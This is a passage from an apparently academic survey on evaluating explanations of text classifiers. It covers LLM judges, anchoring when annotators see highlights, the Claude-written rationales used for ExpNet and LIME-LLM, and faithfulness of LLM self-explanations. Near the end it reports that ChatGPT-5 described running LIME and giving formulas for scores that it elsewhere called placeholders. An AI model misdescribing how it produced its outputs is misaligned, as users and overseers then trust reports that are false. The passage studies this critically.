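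The improvement is valuable whatever caused it, but the explainer may not account for all of it. No comparison group chose words to remove from a simple list of the most common ones. People with common sense might have removed "Posting" from that list too.

### Language models as raters

Studies with people are slow and expensive, which makes language models attractive substitutes. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate explanations on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how much an explanation helps someone decide what to do). The model scored each quality from 1 to 7 while playing the part of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an ordinary user. The explanations were for models that use tables of data instead of text.

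The main result is a rank correlation of 0.693 between model scores and human ratings. The ratings came from 48 people who judged explanations of a single case, a telephone customer who might cancel a contract. Averaging their ratings of four explanations on each of eight qualities gave 32 pairs of human and model scores.

Pooling different qualities can produce a high correlation even if the model can't tell good explanations from bad ones. Suppose that people and a model rate two explanations, A and B:

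| Rating | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of A | 6 | 5 |
| Clarity of B | 5 | 6 |
| Actionability of A | 3 | 2 |
| Actionability of B | 2 | 3 |

The model and people disagree about which explanation is clearer and about which is more actionable. The rank correlation over all four rows is still 0.6, because both the model and people give higher scores for clarity than for actionability. GPT-5.4's real ratings had a similar gap, averaging 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability. The correlations within single qualities ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability. Each of these correlations is based on only four explanations, so Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues rightly call the patterns exploratory.

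GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings are even harder to interpret. For SHAP and LIME, they had a correlation of −0.127 with a deletion score. Their correlation with the stability of the explanations was as high as 0.75, but this may only reflect that SHAP was generally more stable and got higher ratings. The prompt named the method behind each explanation, so GPT-5.4 could have been rating the method's reputation. It also couldn't change the input to see whether the prediction changed. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend such ratings for screening, not as a replacement for studies with people.

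A language model can also make predictions instead of giving ratings. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) tested explanations from three question-answering models, using 1,204 pairs of questions. GPT-5-mini saw the first question, a model's answer to it and a second question about the same passage, then predicted the model's answer to the second question. An explanation's score was the change in the share of exactly correct predictions when GPT-5-mini also saw the explanation of the first answer.

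Naming the most important word changed this share by −1.1 to 0.6 percentage points. Quoting the most important sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, and the model's own step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24 points.

These scores do not show that the highlighted words were wrong. If a model answered "Arthur Woolf" to a question about who patented an engine, knowing that "Arthur" was important is almost no help in predicting its answer to a different question. The higher scores are also ambiguous. The prompts printed in the paper do not include the passage, so a quoted sentence also gives GPT-5-mini facts it would otherwise lack. For one model, a randomly chosen sentence raised the score by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the sentence ranked first.

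Hong and Roth found direct evidence that much of the benefit from a model's reasoning was not specific to that model. Reasoning from a Llama model improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2, about three quarters as much. The benefit also depended on the predictor: quoting Llama's most important sentence improved predictions by 16.9 points with GPT-5-mini but by 3.9 with DeepSeek-R1.

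An earlier study by the same researchers, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), describes this kind of prediction as a special case of faithfulness. A prediction has an advantage over a rating because it can be wrong. But a correct prediction is evidence of faithfulness only if the explanation supplied information about the model, and the results with borrowed reasoning show how much information about the passage can help. Hong and Roth leave open how closely their scores match what people would do.

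### Can agreement with people validate a judge?

Agreement with human ratings is a sensible test for qualities that depend on human opinion, such as clarity. A language model that predicts how clear people will find an explanation could save a designer many surveys. But whether an explanation is faithful depends on the classifier, so people's ratings of faithfulness can be wrong.

Suppose that human ratings have a correlation of 0.03 with true faithfulness and that a language model's ratings have a correlation of 0.693 with the human ones. Let $r_{MH}$ be the correlation between model and human ratings, and $r_{HF}$ the correlation between human ratings and faithfulness. For the same set of explanations, the correlation between the model's ratings and faithfulness must lie in the range

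$$r_{MH}\,r_{HF} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{MH}^2)(1-r_{HF}^2)} .$$

With these numbers, it could be anywhere from −0.70 to 0.74. The agreement therefore gives almost no information about whether the model recognises faithful explanations. Perfect agreement would be worse, because the model's ratings would then have the same correlation of 0.03. (The two figures come from different studies, and the one from the thesis does not measure faithfulness in the sense used here, so this is only an illustration.)

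Ratings might track faithfulness better in other settings, but researchers would have to show this separately. A better check would use explanations with known faults. Researchers could take a classifier that is known to rely on a planted name and show a judge two explanations, one that includes the name and one that replaces it with a sensible word such as "superb". A judge that prefers the second is rating plausibility, even if it agrees closely with people.

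## Can a model's highlights guide people who are building a rationale dataset?

An annotator who starts from an unmarked text has to search all of it for reasons. It may be quicker to run an explainer first and let the annotator accept, remove or add to its highlights. If the classifier is accurate, many of its most influential words will probably be good reasons for the label, so annotators would spend much of their time confirming words like "superb". TOKI relied on a similar overlap when it drew keywords from highlights.

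A model's suggestions can save annotators a lot of time. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, gave four policy experts a language model's suggestions for assigning topics to paragraphs of interview transcripts. The three experts with usable timings averaged 96 words a minute without suggestions and 225 with them, although one sped up by only 18%. Computing highlights also costs money, but computer time is much cheaper than a trained annotator's time.

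### Using highlights without any correction

Khaleel, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *IDC*, left the annotators out altogether. They wanted to turn any labeled dataset into one with marked words, which they call pseudo ground truth. Their most successful method builds a list of words for each class:

1. Train a network to classify the texts, and keep the texts that it classifies correctly.
2. Use gradients to score how much each word in those texts contributed to the correct class.
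3. Average each word's scores over all the texts of a class.
4. Put the word on the list for that class if its average is at least 0.3 and exceeds its average for any other class by at least 0.25.

Every listed word counts as a reason for its class wherever it occurs. A word can belong to only one class, so if "great" is on the positive list, it can't be part of a reason for a negative label, even in "not a great movie".

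Another of their methods searches, without a classifier, for a small set of words for each class. Every training text in the class must contain at least one of these words, and texts in other classes should contain as few of them as possible. A combined method takes its candidate words from the gradient scores and then runs the same search.

To check the lists, two people marked the important words in 250 Amazon reviews. Their agreement with each other was only 0.39 on Cohen's kappa. The table shows how well each list agreed with each person.

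| Source of the list | Agreement with the first person | Agreement with the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Word distribution | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Combined method | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The gradient list agreed with the second person slightly better than the first person did. That is a respectable result for a list that needed no annotation time, but the agreement of 0.39 between the two people is a low standard for comparison. The other two lists agreed with people hardly better than chance. Khaleel and colleagues used only 5,000 reviews to build them because the search is slow, and they expect larger samples to help.

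They then used the lists to rank six explainers on film reviews. Four of them, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, had a kappa of 0.58 or 0.59 with the gradient list. Plain gradients reached 0.33 and attention 0.16. The leading explainers make calculations similar to the one that produced the list, which may explain some of their advantage.

The list based on word distribution gave a similar ranking, with 0.25 for each of the top four methods, 0.17 for plain gradients and 0.09 for attention. This is evidence that resemblance doesn't fully explain the ranking. But it is weak evidence about human reasons, because the list had little in common with the words people marked. The word-distribution method could easily choose a shortcut such as "Anna" as a reason for "positive".

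In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, Simons (2023) used the words selected by a network, ExPred, as the right answers instead of a word list. To check a claim against a source text, ExPred selects words from the source, replaces the others with full stops, and then classifies the claim from what remains. Simons ran LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients on 200 claims and compared their top-scoring words with ExPred's selection.

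None of the three methods closely matched ExPred's selection, however many top words Simons counted. Integrated gradients matched best among the highest-scoring words, but the comparison was unfair because Simons gave that method a text ExPred had already reduced to its selection, while LIME and Kernel SHAP worked from the full source. LIME and Kernel SHAP also had only 300 altered copies per text, because even that many took about half an hour.

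A small survey suggests that 300 copies were too few for long texts. Its 19 participants ranked integrated gradients first for three of five claims, but most often ranked it last for the two with shorter sources. The poor match with ExPred also doesn't show that the explainers were wrong, since ExPred's second stage may not have used many of the selected words.

### Agreement among explainers

A word that LIME, word omission and a gradient method all highlight seems a safer suggestion than one that only LIME highlights, but explainers often disagree. Simons found rank correlations of 0.01 to 0.05 between the three methods, no better than chance, though the small number of copies may partly explain this.

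That excuse doesn't apply to Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, who used enough copies for the explanations to settle down. They compared six explainers on a network that sorts news sentences by topic. One of their measures is the share of top words that two explanations $A$ and $B$ have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A)\cap\text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

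A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a shared word only if it has the same position in both rankings. If one explainer ranks "Anna" first and "superb" second and another reverses them, their feature agreement is 1 and their rank agreement is 0.

For the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical sentence, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of explainers. This matters less for annotation, because an annotator who sees plain highlights doesn't see their order. But feature agreement was also low for most pairs. Even two closely related gradient methods shared only 61% of their top words. A team that used LIME to suggest words could therefore end up with a quite different dataset than a team that used gradients.

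Data scientists have no established way to choose between conflicting explanations. In interviews with Krishna and colleagues, 21 of 25 said they had encountered such conflicts. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a study of explanations for text summaries, reports that attempts to merge explanations by averaging ranks or keeping the top words usually fail to find the cause of the disagreement.

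One reason explainers disagree is that they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement indicates a problem only if two methods alter the text in the same way and measure the same output against the same starting point. Otherwise, we have no reason to expect them to agree.

Agreement among explainers is also hard to interpret. Suppose three explainers each judge a word correctly 70% of the time. A majority vote is right 78% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 70% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. Krishna and colleagues found that gradient methods agree much more with one another than with LIME or Kernel SHAP, so a vote among three gradient methods adds little. And if a classifier relies on the name "Anna", every faithful explainer should highlight it, even though the name doesn't justify the review's label.

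### What annotators would have to correct

A highlight shows which words influenced the classifier, and the annotator has to decide whether those words justify the label. Most people would remove the highlight from the name "Anna". They might leave it on "Muslim" in a hateful post, or on "President" in an article about world news, because both words fit the label. Accepting those highlights would add the classifier's biases to the dataset.

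The words annotators remove are worth saving in a separate file. If many people reject a word that the explainer keeps highlighting, the word may be a shortcut. Crowd workers in the LIME study improved the newsgroup classifier by identifying such words. An assisted annotation project could therefore produce a useful list of suspected faults even if its rationales were imperfect.

Words that the highlights miss are a bigger problem because nothing draws the annotator's attention to them. Annotators who looked for all the evidence in ERASER's film reviews marked about 150 tokens in a review of average length. Many of those are small words inside longer phrases, but LIME highlights only ten words by default, so the annotator would still have to do most of the marking.

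Experts can leave gaps of this kind unfilled, as Choi and colleagues saw when they had experts list topics before assigning them to paragraphs. Two experts received 22 suggestions from the language model and mostly grouped or removed them instead of adding their own, finishing with 12 topics. The two who worked without suggestions finished with 27.

A longer list isn't necessarily better, and each group had only two people. But five of the 20 topics on the final list, which all four experts settled on, matched none of the model's suggestions. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended firmly although it came up in only a small part of the transcripts.

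Annotators also have an incentive to stop early. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) asked 73 crowd workers to write quiz questions about short passages and found measurable signs that some were saving effort, such as copying wording from the passage. The easiest way to save effort when reviewing highlights is to accept them unchanged.

### Do people follow suggestions too readily?

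Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards a suggestion they have already seen. The experiments below tested anchoring with suggested labels, topics and short explanations, so they are only indirect evidence about highlights from an explainer.

Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) report reassuring results in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*. They had 21 students classify tweets by their attitude to government measures against the pandemic. One group worked without suggestions, one received them from a fixed model, and one received them from a model that kept learning from the student's answers. Experts had already labeled 60 of the tweets, which served as a check.

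| Group | Agreement between students (Fleiss' kappa) | Accuracy on the 60 checked tweets |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Fixed model | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Updated model | 0.65 | 0.83 |

The students corrected many suggestions. Those with the fixed model accepted 73% in the first round and 72% in the second, so they did not become less critical.

The gain in accuracy was measured on 60 of the 200 expert-labeled tweets the model had been trained on. On those 60, 97% of the fixed model's suggestions were right, so a student who accepted every suggestion would have beaten the group's average of 91%. The model was right only 68% of the time on expert-labeled tweets kept out of its training. The study shows that good suggestions help, but it hardly tests what students do with bad ones. The steady acceptance rate also doesn't rule out that students were anchored from the first tweet.

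In *Closing the Loop*, Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to highlights. Eleven people judged whether 200 Instagram posts were advertising. Some of them saw a few key words or phrases that ChatGPT had picked out, such as a brand name, with a short reason but no explicit label. The explanations raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, by about 16%. Everyone who saw the explanations found the key words helpful, but only 37.5% found the reasoning helpful.

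Four people labelled the posts both with and without explanations. Their majority label matched ChatGPT's on 78.5% of posts without explanations and 87.0% with them, a difference of 17 posts. They labelled only slightly more posts as advertising when they saw explanations, so a general shift towards that label can't explain the whole increase. Bertaglia and colleagues see the increase in agreement as a sign of bias towards ChatGPT, but not necessarily of worse labels, because ChatGPT may often have been right. However, the researchers had told ChatGPT to favour "sponsored" when in doubt, so some of its explanations leaned towards that label.

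People may also check reasons less carefully than answers. *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in which a language model answers questions about possible bias in clinical trials and gives a reason for each answer. Experts replaced 42.4% of the answers but edited only 28.7% of the reasons. If both figures cover the same questions, at least 13.7% of the questions got a new answer but kept the model's original reason. Some of these answers may have changed only from "yes" to "probably yes". Even so, the result is a warning for rationale datasets, where the reasons matter most.

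The most recent evidence seems to point the other way. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of hateful and harmless posts that combine text with an image. Annotators saw a model's label and explanation for the text and for the image, then judged the two together. As a check, the same annotators labeled 500 new posts without these hints. Their agreement was 0.59 with the hints and 0.57 without, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the hints had a negligible effect.

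### Why agreement between annotators can't settle the question

Suppose an explainer wrongly highlights "acting" in the Anna review. If a share $q$ of annotators mark the word, the chance that two randomly chosen annotators make the same decision about it is

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 .$$

If 10% of annotators would mark "acting" in a text with no highlights, the chance that two of them agree about the word is 0.82. The chance is the same if a highlight leads 90% of them to mark it, even though the majority has gone from right to wrong. If the highlight leads only half of them to mark it, agreement falls to 0.50, which might look like a sign of independent judgement. Kappa has the same weakness because it also compares annotators only with one another.

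The similar results of 0.59 and 0.57 therefore don't show that hints had little influence. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed with the model in each condition. The annotators had also worked with hints before and may have learned which kinds of words the model tends to highlight.

After filtering, agreement was 0.94 both with and without hints, but this is even less informative. One filter discarded 2,593 posts because annotators lacked a consensus, so high agreement on the remainder is almost guaranteed. Another removed 276 posts where the annotators' consensus contradicted the intention behind the post, which a model had often helped to write. That filter makes the finished dataset fit the intended labels more closely than the annotators' judgements did.

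A better test is to compare people's agreement with the model when they have and haven't seen its suggestions. Choi and colleagues did this in the second part of their study. Each expert assigned topics to one transcript with suggestions and one without, and each transcript went to one expert in each condition. Average agreement with the model was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. It was higher with suggestions for all four experts and all four transcripts.

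This is the strongest evidence that suggestions change what annotators do, although a study of four people can't establish the size of the effect. The suggestions may not have made the work worse, since an expert choosing among 20 topics for every paragraph will overlook some, and a suggestion can be a useful reminder. To tell whether the suggestions helped or hurt, researchers would need to know which ones were wrong.

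### A dataset that favours its own explainer

Even modest anchoring can spoil a dataset meant for comparing explainers. Suppose four words in a longer review justify the label "positive": "superb", "brilliant", "gripping" and "moving". Explainer A highlights "superb", "brilliant", "acting" and "Anna", so two of its four words are right and its true F1 is 0.50. The annotators remove "Anna", accept "acting" and add nothing, so the dataset contains "superb", "brilliant" and "acting".

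Measured against this dataset, A has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/3, which gives an F1 of 0.86. An explainer that highlights exactly the four right words has a precision of 2/4 and a recall of 2/3, so its F1 is 0.57, when it would be 1.00 if the dataset marked the right words. The better explainer scores much lower, although the annotators made only one wrong decision about the words they were shown.

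The next table separates the effects of wrong words and missing words.

| What the annotators do | Words in the dataset | F1 of A | F1 of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove both wrong words and add both missing ones | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Accept "acting" and add both missing words | 5 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Remove both wrong words and add nothing | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Accept "acting" and add nothing | 3 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

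The rival explainer still scores higher if the annotators accept a wrong word but add the missing ones. If they remove every wrong word and add nothing, the two explainers tie. The annotators therefore have to read the rest of the text for missing words, as well as check each highlight.

Choi and colleagues' results show a similar advantage in real data. The language model's suggestions had a precision of 44.0% and a recall of 57.7% when measured against topics that experts chose without help. The same suggestions had a precision of 71.4% and a recall of 79.5% when measured against topics that experts chose after seeing them. A researcher with only the assisted annotations would have rated the model much higher than one with only the unassisted annotations would.

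Explainers similar to A would share its advantage, since they tend to find the same words. The dataset also depends on which classifier A explained. If that classifier never used "gripping", the word is likely to be missing from the dataset's rationales, and a faithful explanation of another classifier that did use it would score lower for highlighting it.

### Safeguards

The most useful precaution is a blind control group of randomly chosen annotators, who mark the same texts as the others but without seeing the highlights. If A's highlights have an F1 of 0.80 against the assisted marks and 0.55 against the blind ones, the difference measures how much the highlights changed the result. Random assignment matters because annotators differ in how much they mark. The blind group should also have no earlier experience with the highlights. The check by Sun and colleagues was weaker because its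 annotators had already worked with them.

Projects can also pool highlights from several explainers without showing annotators which explainer chose each word. In the example, pooling the highlights of A and the rival would show the annotators all four right words. If they still accepted "acting" and removed "Anna", the dataset would have five words, and the rival would beat A by 0.89 to 0.67. The pool should include different types of explainer, since several gradient methods would mostly highlight the same words. Pooling would still disadvantage a later explainer that finds good words that no explainer in the pool had highlighted.

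Adding decoys, which are randomly chosen words highlighted like the others, would show how readily annotators accept a bad suggestion. Suppose annotators accept 16% of the decoys, while the blind group marks 4% of the same words. The highlighting then accounts for about 12 percentage points. The blind group is necessary because a random word is sometimes a good reason. Decoys such as "the" would be too easy to reject, so decoys should resemble the explainer's choices, for example by highlighting a different adjective in place of one it chose. Too many decoys would take up the time that the highlights were supposed to save.

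Annotators can also mark each text before they see the highlights, then add any reasons they overlooked. The project keeps both versions, so it still has the marks made before the annotator saw any suggestion for that text, but it gives up most of the savings. After hundreds of texts, annotators may still start to look for the kinds of words the explainer usually highlights, so the first version is not a perfect substitute for a blind group.

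For comparing explainers, the simplest rule is to have people mark the test set without seeing the model's highlights and to use assisted marks only for training. Chintalapati and colleagues followed this rule in their work on clinical trials. Experts completed 276 assessments with the tool and 245 without it, and the team published both sets but tested language models only on the 245. They acknowledge that the tool may have anchored its users and leave measuring that effect to later work.

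A blind test set can be cheap if the texts are short and easy. ERASER's thorough marking of film reviews cost 70 cents per review, and at that rate two people could each mark 200 reviews for about $280 in total. At $13 per medical article, the same plan would cost $5,200, and a project might have to use fewer texts.

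## Can a large language model mark the words instead of people?

A language model can mark the words that justify a label somebody else supplied, as an annotator does, or it can classify a text itself and then list the words behind its own decision. Marks for a supplied label only have to be plausible. For example, "superb" is a good mark for the positive label of the Anna review if people would agree with it, however the model arrived at it. An explanation of the model's own decision also has to be faithful, which means that it names the words that led to the decision. If the model classified the review itself and gives "superb" as its reason, the answer may be false, because the decision could have depended on the name "Anna".

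Language models are attractive as annotators because they are cheap. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026) puts the cost of marking opinions at $0.017 to $0.036 per sentence, which covers three passes by language models and a final decision between them. One pass by a crowd worker costs about $0.55 per sentence. Marking 6,000 sentences would therefore cost roughly $100 to $220 with language models and $3,300 with one pass by crowd workers.

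### Claude as the annotator for ExpNet

In *Learning to Explain*, George Mihaila introduces ExpNet, a small neural network that turns BERT's attention weights into a score for each word. ExpNet learns from texts with marked words. HateXplain has such marks, but Mihaila also wanted to use SST-2, the version of SST with only positive and negative labels, and CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For these two, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the training rationales in three stages:

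1. Mihaila compared four language models on HateXplain, using several prompts, and measured how well their highlights matched the annotators' marks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best.
2. For each of the other two tasks, Mihaila used 30 sentences with human marks to refine the instructions, then chose the best of seven prompts.
3. Claude labeled the training texts and marked the words that justified its labels. Mihaila kept only texts where Claude's label was correct and removed some incoherent highlights after spot checks. This left 5,971 training texts for SST-2 and 2,426 for CoLA.

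In the third stage, Claude marks words that support labels it chose itself. These words only have to be good reasons for the correct label. Because ExpNet explains BERT, they don't have to be the words Claude relied on, as they would in a self-explanation.

Compared with human marks, Claude's marks had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.92 on CoLA, but only 0.58 and 0.77 on SST-2. Mihaila's explanation is that grammatical errors are usually in one place, while sentiment depends more on context. Both results are probably a little optimistic, because the same scores were used to choose the prompt.

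### What these errors would do to a reference standard

Suppose people mark 100 words in a set of film reviews. Based on its SST-2 scores, Claude would mark about 133 words, made up of 77 of those 100 and 56 others. The table shows how three explainers would score if a researcher used Claude's marks as the right answers.

| What the explainer highlights | F1 against people's marks | F1 against Claude's marks |
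|---|---|---|
| All 100 words that people marked | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Only the 77 words that both marked | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| All 133 words that Claude marked | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The order is completely reversed, with an explainer that finds every good reason scoring lower than one that leaves out the 23 reasons Claude overlooked. If Claude's errors were random, they would mostly lower every explainer's score and distort the ranking less. Consistent errors, such as marking a whole phrase instead of its key adjective, would favor explainers that make the same errors.

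Real explainers often have similar scores. In Mihaila's SST-2 results, eight of the twelve established methods have an F1 between 0.28 and 0.35. A standard with this many errors can't reliably rank them.

### Did people mark the test texts or check Claude's marks?

Errors in the training data don't invalidate the final test if people marked the test texts themselves. According to the main text of *Learning to Explain*, two people independently annotated the test sets for SST-2 and CoLA. The appendix instead describes two people who "independently verify a subset of LLM-generated rationales", covering 195 of the 436 SST-2 test texts and 51 of the 161 CoLA texts.

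The two people's agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, is 0.84 for SST-2 and 0.64 for CoLA. The SST-2 figure is high for word marks, given that HateXplain's annotators reached 0.49, but SST-2 texts are short and often contain an obvious word of praise or blame. The paper doesn't make clear which procedure the annotators followed. If both started from Claude's highlights, their agreement may partly reflect anchoring on the same suggestions, and the marks on the remaining 241 SST-2 texts and 110 CoLA texts might then be Claude's alone.

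An independent check was available for SST-2. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) uses two published sets of human marks, covering 263 and 250 English sentences from the dataset's validation and test data. Mihaila's test set also comes from the validation data, so it probably shares some sentences with these sets. Comparing the marks on the shared sentences would show how closely the ExpNet test marks match those of people who worked without Claude.

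ExpNet's result on HateXplain avoids most of this problem. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two datasets at a time and tested it on the third. For the HateXplain test, ExpNet learned only from Claude's marks on SST-2 and CoLA, and Mihaila compared its output with marks that crowd workers had finished years earlier. ExpNet's F1 was 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best established explainer. Claude's marks therefore seem good enough to teach a network something about which words people choose, although HateXplain had already influenced the choice of Claude and the prompts.

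This is still a result about plausibility, not about which words BERT used.

### How random highlights beat twelve explainers

On CoLA, randomly chosen words had an F1 of 0.387, while the best of the twelve established explainers had 0.356. (The paper counts thirteen baselines because it includes the random one.) This is more likely due to the scoring method than to the explainers being worse than chance.

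Mihaila turned each established explainer's scores into highlights by keeping a fixed number of top-scoring words. The number was supposed to be the average length of a rationale in the training data: 3 words for SST-2, 9 for HateXplain and 15 for CoLA. CoLA sentences with fewer than 15 words were therefore highlighted in full, so the explainers found 88 to 100% of the marked words in CoLA, but with a precision of only about 0.2.

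If a share $q$ of the words is marked, highlighting all of them gives a precision of $q$ and a recall of 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q}.$$

For $q = 0.215$, this is 0.354, which is almost exactly what several explainers scored. Their word rankings had hardly any effect because nearly every word was highlighted.

That explains why the twelve scores are low and close together, but not why random highlighting scored highest. If a random method highlights a share $p$ of the words, its expected precision is $q$ and its recall is $p$, so its F1 is about $2pq/(p+q)$. This increases with $p$, so it is greatest when every word is highlighted. On the same texts and marks, random highlighting should therefore score no higher than 0.354 on average.

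The random method's precision was 0.388, which implies that about 39% of the words it could choose from were marked, not 21.5%. It was probably scored on different texts or marks, or with words counted differently. Its score can't be compared with the others until someone finds the reason for the difference.

The figure of 15 is also suspicious. The explainers highlighted at most 15 words per sentence, 21.5% of those highlights were correct, and together they covered nearly all the marked words. The test sentences must therefore have averaged only about three marked words each, or fewer.

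ExpNet could choose how many words to highlight, which gave it a large advantage on CoLA, where it scored 0.468. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) gives a fairer comparison because it doesn't require a fixed number of highlights. It is the chance that an explainer ranks a randomly chosen marked word above an unmarked one. By AUROC, ExpNet came first on SST-2, but some gradient methods were slightly better on CoLA and HateXplain.

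### Using model-written marks only to develop a method

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same annotation procedure for a safer purpose. Its explainer replaces LIME's broken texts with fluent ones. Where LIME would delete "superb" from the Anna review, a language model replaces it with another word. The explainer needs only 20 altered copies of each text. The replacements should preserve the predicted label in half of the copies and change it in the other half.

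The researchers used model-written rationales only to improve the instructions for this rewriting. For the final test, they used 150 texts marked by people, 50 from each dataset. An error in a model-written rationale might produce worse instructions, but it wouldn't change the right answers in the test.

However, the uncertainty about ExpNet's marks also applies to the test marks in *LIME-LLM*. The two papers give the same agreement figures and the same conflicting accounts of how people annotated the texts. *LIME-LLM* also names Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the author of the development rationales in one place and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in another. If the SST-2 and CoLA test marks began as Claude's suggestions, a method that uses Claude to rewrite texts may have an advantage.

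HateXplain is again the cleaner test. LIME-LLM's AUROC there was 0.627, compared with 0.579 for integrated gradients, though on only 50 texts. Standard LIME scored 0.336 on HateXplain and 0.255 on CoLA, both below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing LIME's ranking on CoLA would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's 0.598. Such low scores suggest a fault in the comparison, such as explaining the wrong class, so they are poor evidence that LIME-LLM is better than LIME.

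### Do other models mark words as people do?

Claude marked too many words on SST-2, but other models have marked too few. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) reports that language models marked an average of 1.93 words, while people marked about five. Even if all the models' words were right, recall would be only about 0.39.

The natural standard for judging a model's marks is how well people agree with one another. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, asked models and people to mark propaganda techniques, translation errors and mistakes in generated text. The models agreed only moderately with people, but made errors about as often as skilled crowd workers. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) compared models with two independent sets of human marks on 186 samples. Some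 models agreed with a human annotator more closely than the two sets agreed with each other. The agreement scores leave out samples where a model produced an invalid answer, so they overstate how well the models would do on a whole dataset.

A more recent result is less favorable. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (October 2026) reports an overlap of 0.45 between people who marked translation errors, but only 0.30 to 0.31 between people and each of four language models. Finding translation errors is different from justifying a sentiment label, so the gap may not carry over to text classification. Still, it shows that we can't assume a newer model marks words as people do.

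High agreement can also hide a loss of variety in the marks. If each person marks the obvious words plus a few personal choices, a model that marks only the obvious ones may agree with everyone better than they agree with one another. Muscato and colleagues recommend keeping such differences for hate speech, but a model tuned to reproduce the majority's marks would probably discard them.

### When the model explains its own decision

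Brandl and Eberle asked four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to classify texts and then mark the words behind their correct answers. The texts were film reviews in English, Danish and Italian, news articles with possible signs of forced labor, and claims about climate change with evidence from Wikipedia. The table shows the agreement between models and people, measured by Cohen's kappa.

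| Task | Agreement between models and people |
|---|---|
| English film reviews | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Forced labor: excessive overtime | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Forced labor: abuse of vulnerability | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Climate claims | 0.12 to 0.24 |

Overtime is easier to recognize from words such as "hours" and "day" than abuse of vulnerability, which an article may only imply. On the climate claims, the human annotators' agreement with one another was also low, at 0.36, but every model scored lower.

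To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the marked words one or a few at a time and measured how much the correct answer's lead over the alternative shrank. Masking the words the models marked had at least as much effect as masking the words people marked, and at first it had more effect than masking words chosen by two gradient-based explainers.

The comparison with human marks is reasonably fair, but the one with the explainers is not. For both human and model marks, the researchers repeatedly searched for the marked words whose removal changed the answer most and masked those first. For the gradient-based explainers, they followed each explainer's own ranking. When they masked the models' marks in random order, the initial effect was much weaker. The models' lists therefore included influential words, but the search was needed to identify them.

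Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, reach a more negative conclusion. They had Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and a small Llama model decide whether pairs of records described the same item, such as a product or restaurant, and score the words and fields behind their answers. They used ten datasets and three prompts: a plain request, one with ten worked examples, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

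Changing the prompt often changed the explanation. For Claude and Llama, the rank correlation between two explanations of the same pair was often between 0 and 0.5, and for ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6. To measure faithfulness, Teofili and colleagues removed a growing share of the top-ranked words or fields and calculated the area under the resulting accuracy curve. A smaller area is better, because accuracy should fall quickly when the important parts are removed. Self-explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32, while separate explainers scored below 0.1 on nearly all datasets.

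This appears to contradict Brandl and Eberle, but in both studies the words that scored best were found by altering the input and seeing how the output changed. Brandl and Eberle applied such a search to the models' marks, while Teofili and colleagues compared unaided self-explanations with explainers that alter the input. Finding words this way gives the same advantage here that LIME has in other deletion tests.

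Other results from Teofili and colleagues don't depend on that advantage. When the models had to suggest changes to a record that would reverse their own answers, changes to whole fields worked only 63 to 81% of the time. Claude's explanations were also much less faithful when its answers were wrong, unless the prompt included worked examples. This is a serious weakness because developers most need to know a model's reasons when it has made a mistake.

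The researchers then asked each model 20 times how it had calculated its scores. ChatGPT-5 usually described running LIME and supplied the formula, but in some answers it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described an informal rule and stated that it had not run LIME. Llama's accounts varied from one record to the next. These accounts are self-explanations too, so they can't reveal how the models produced the scores, but they do show why a precise-looking score from a language model isn't a measurement like LIME's.

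### Has the model seen the marks before?

Language models learn from web text, which may include the datasets used to test them. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) distinguishes contamination with a dataset's texts alone from contamination with both texts and labels. For rationales, the training data may also include the marked words.

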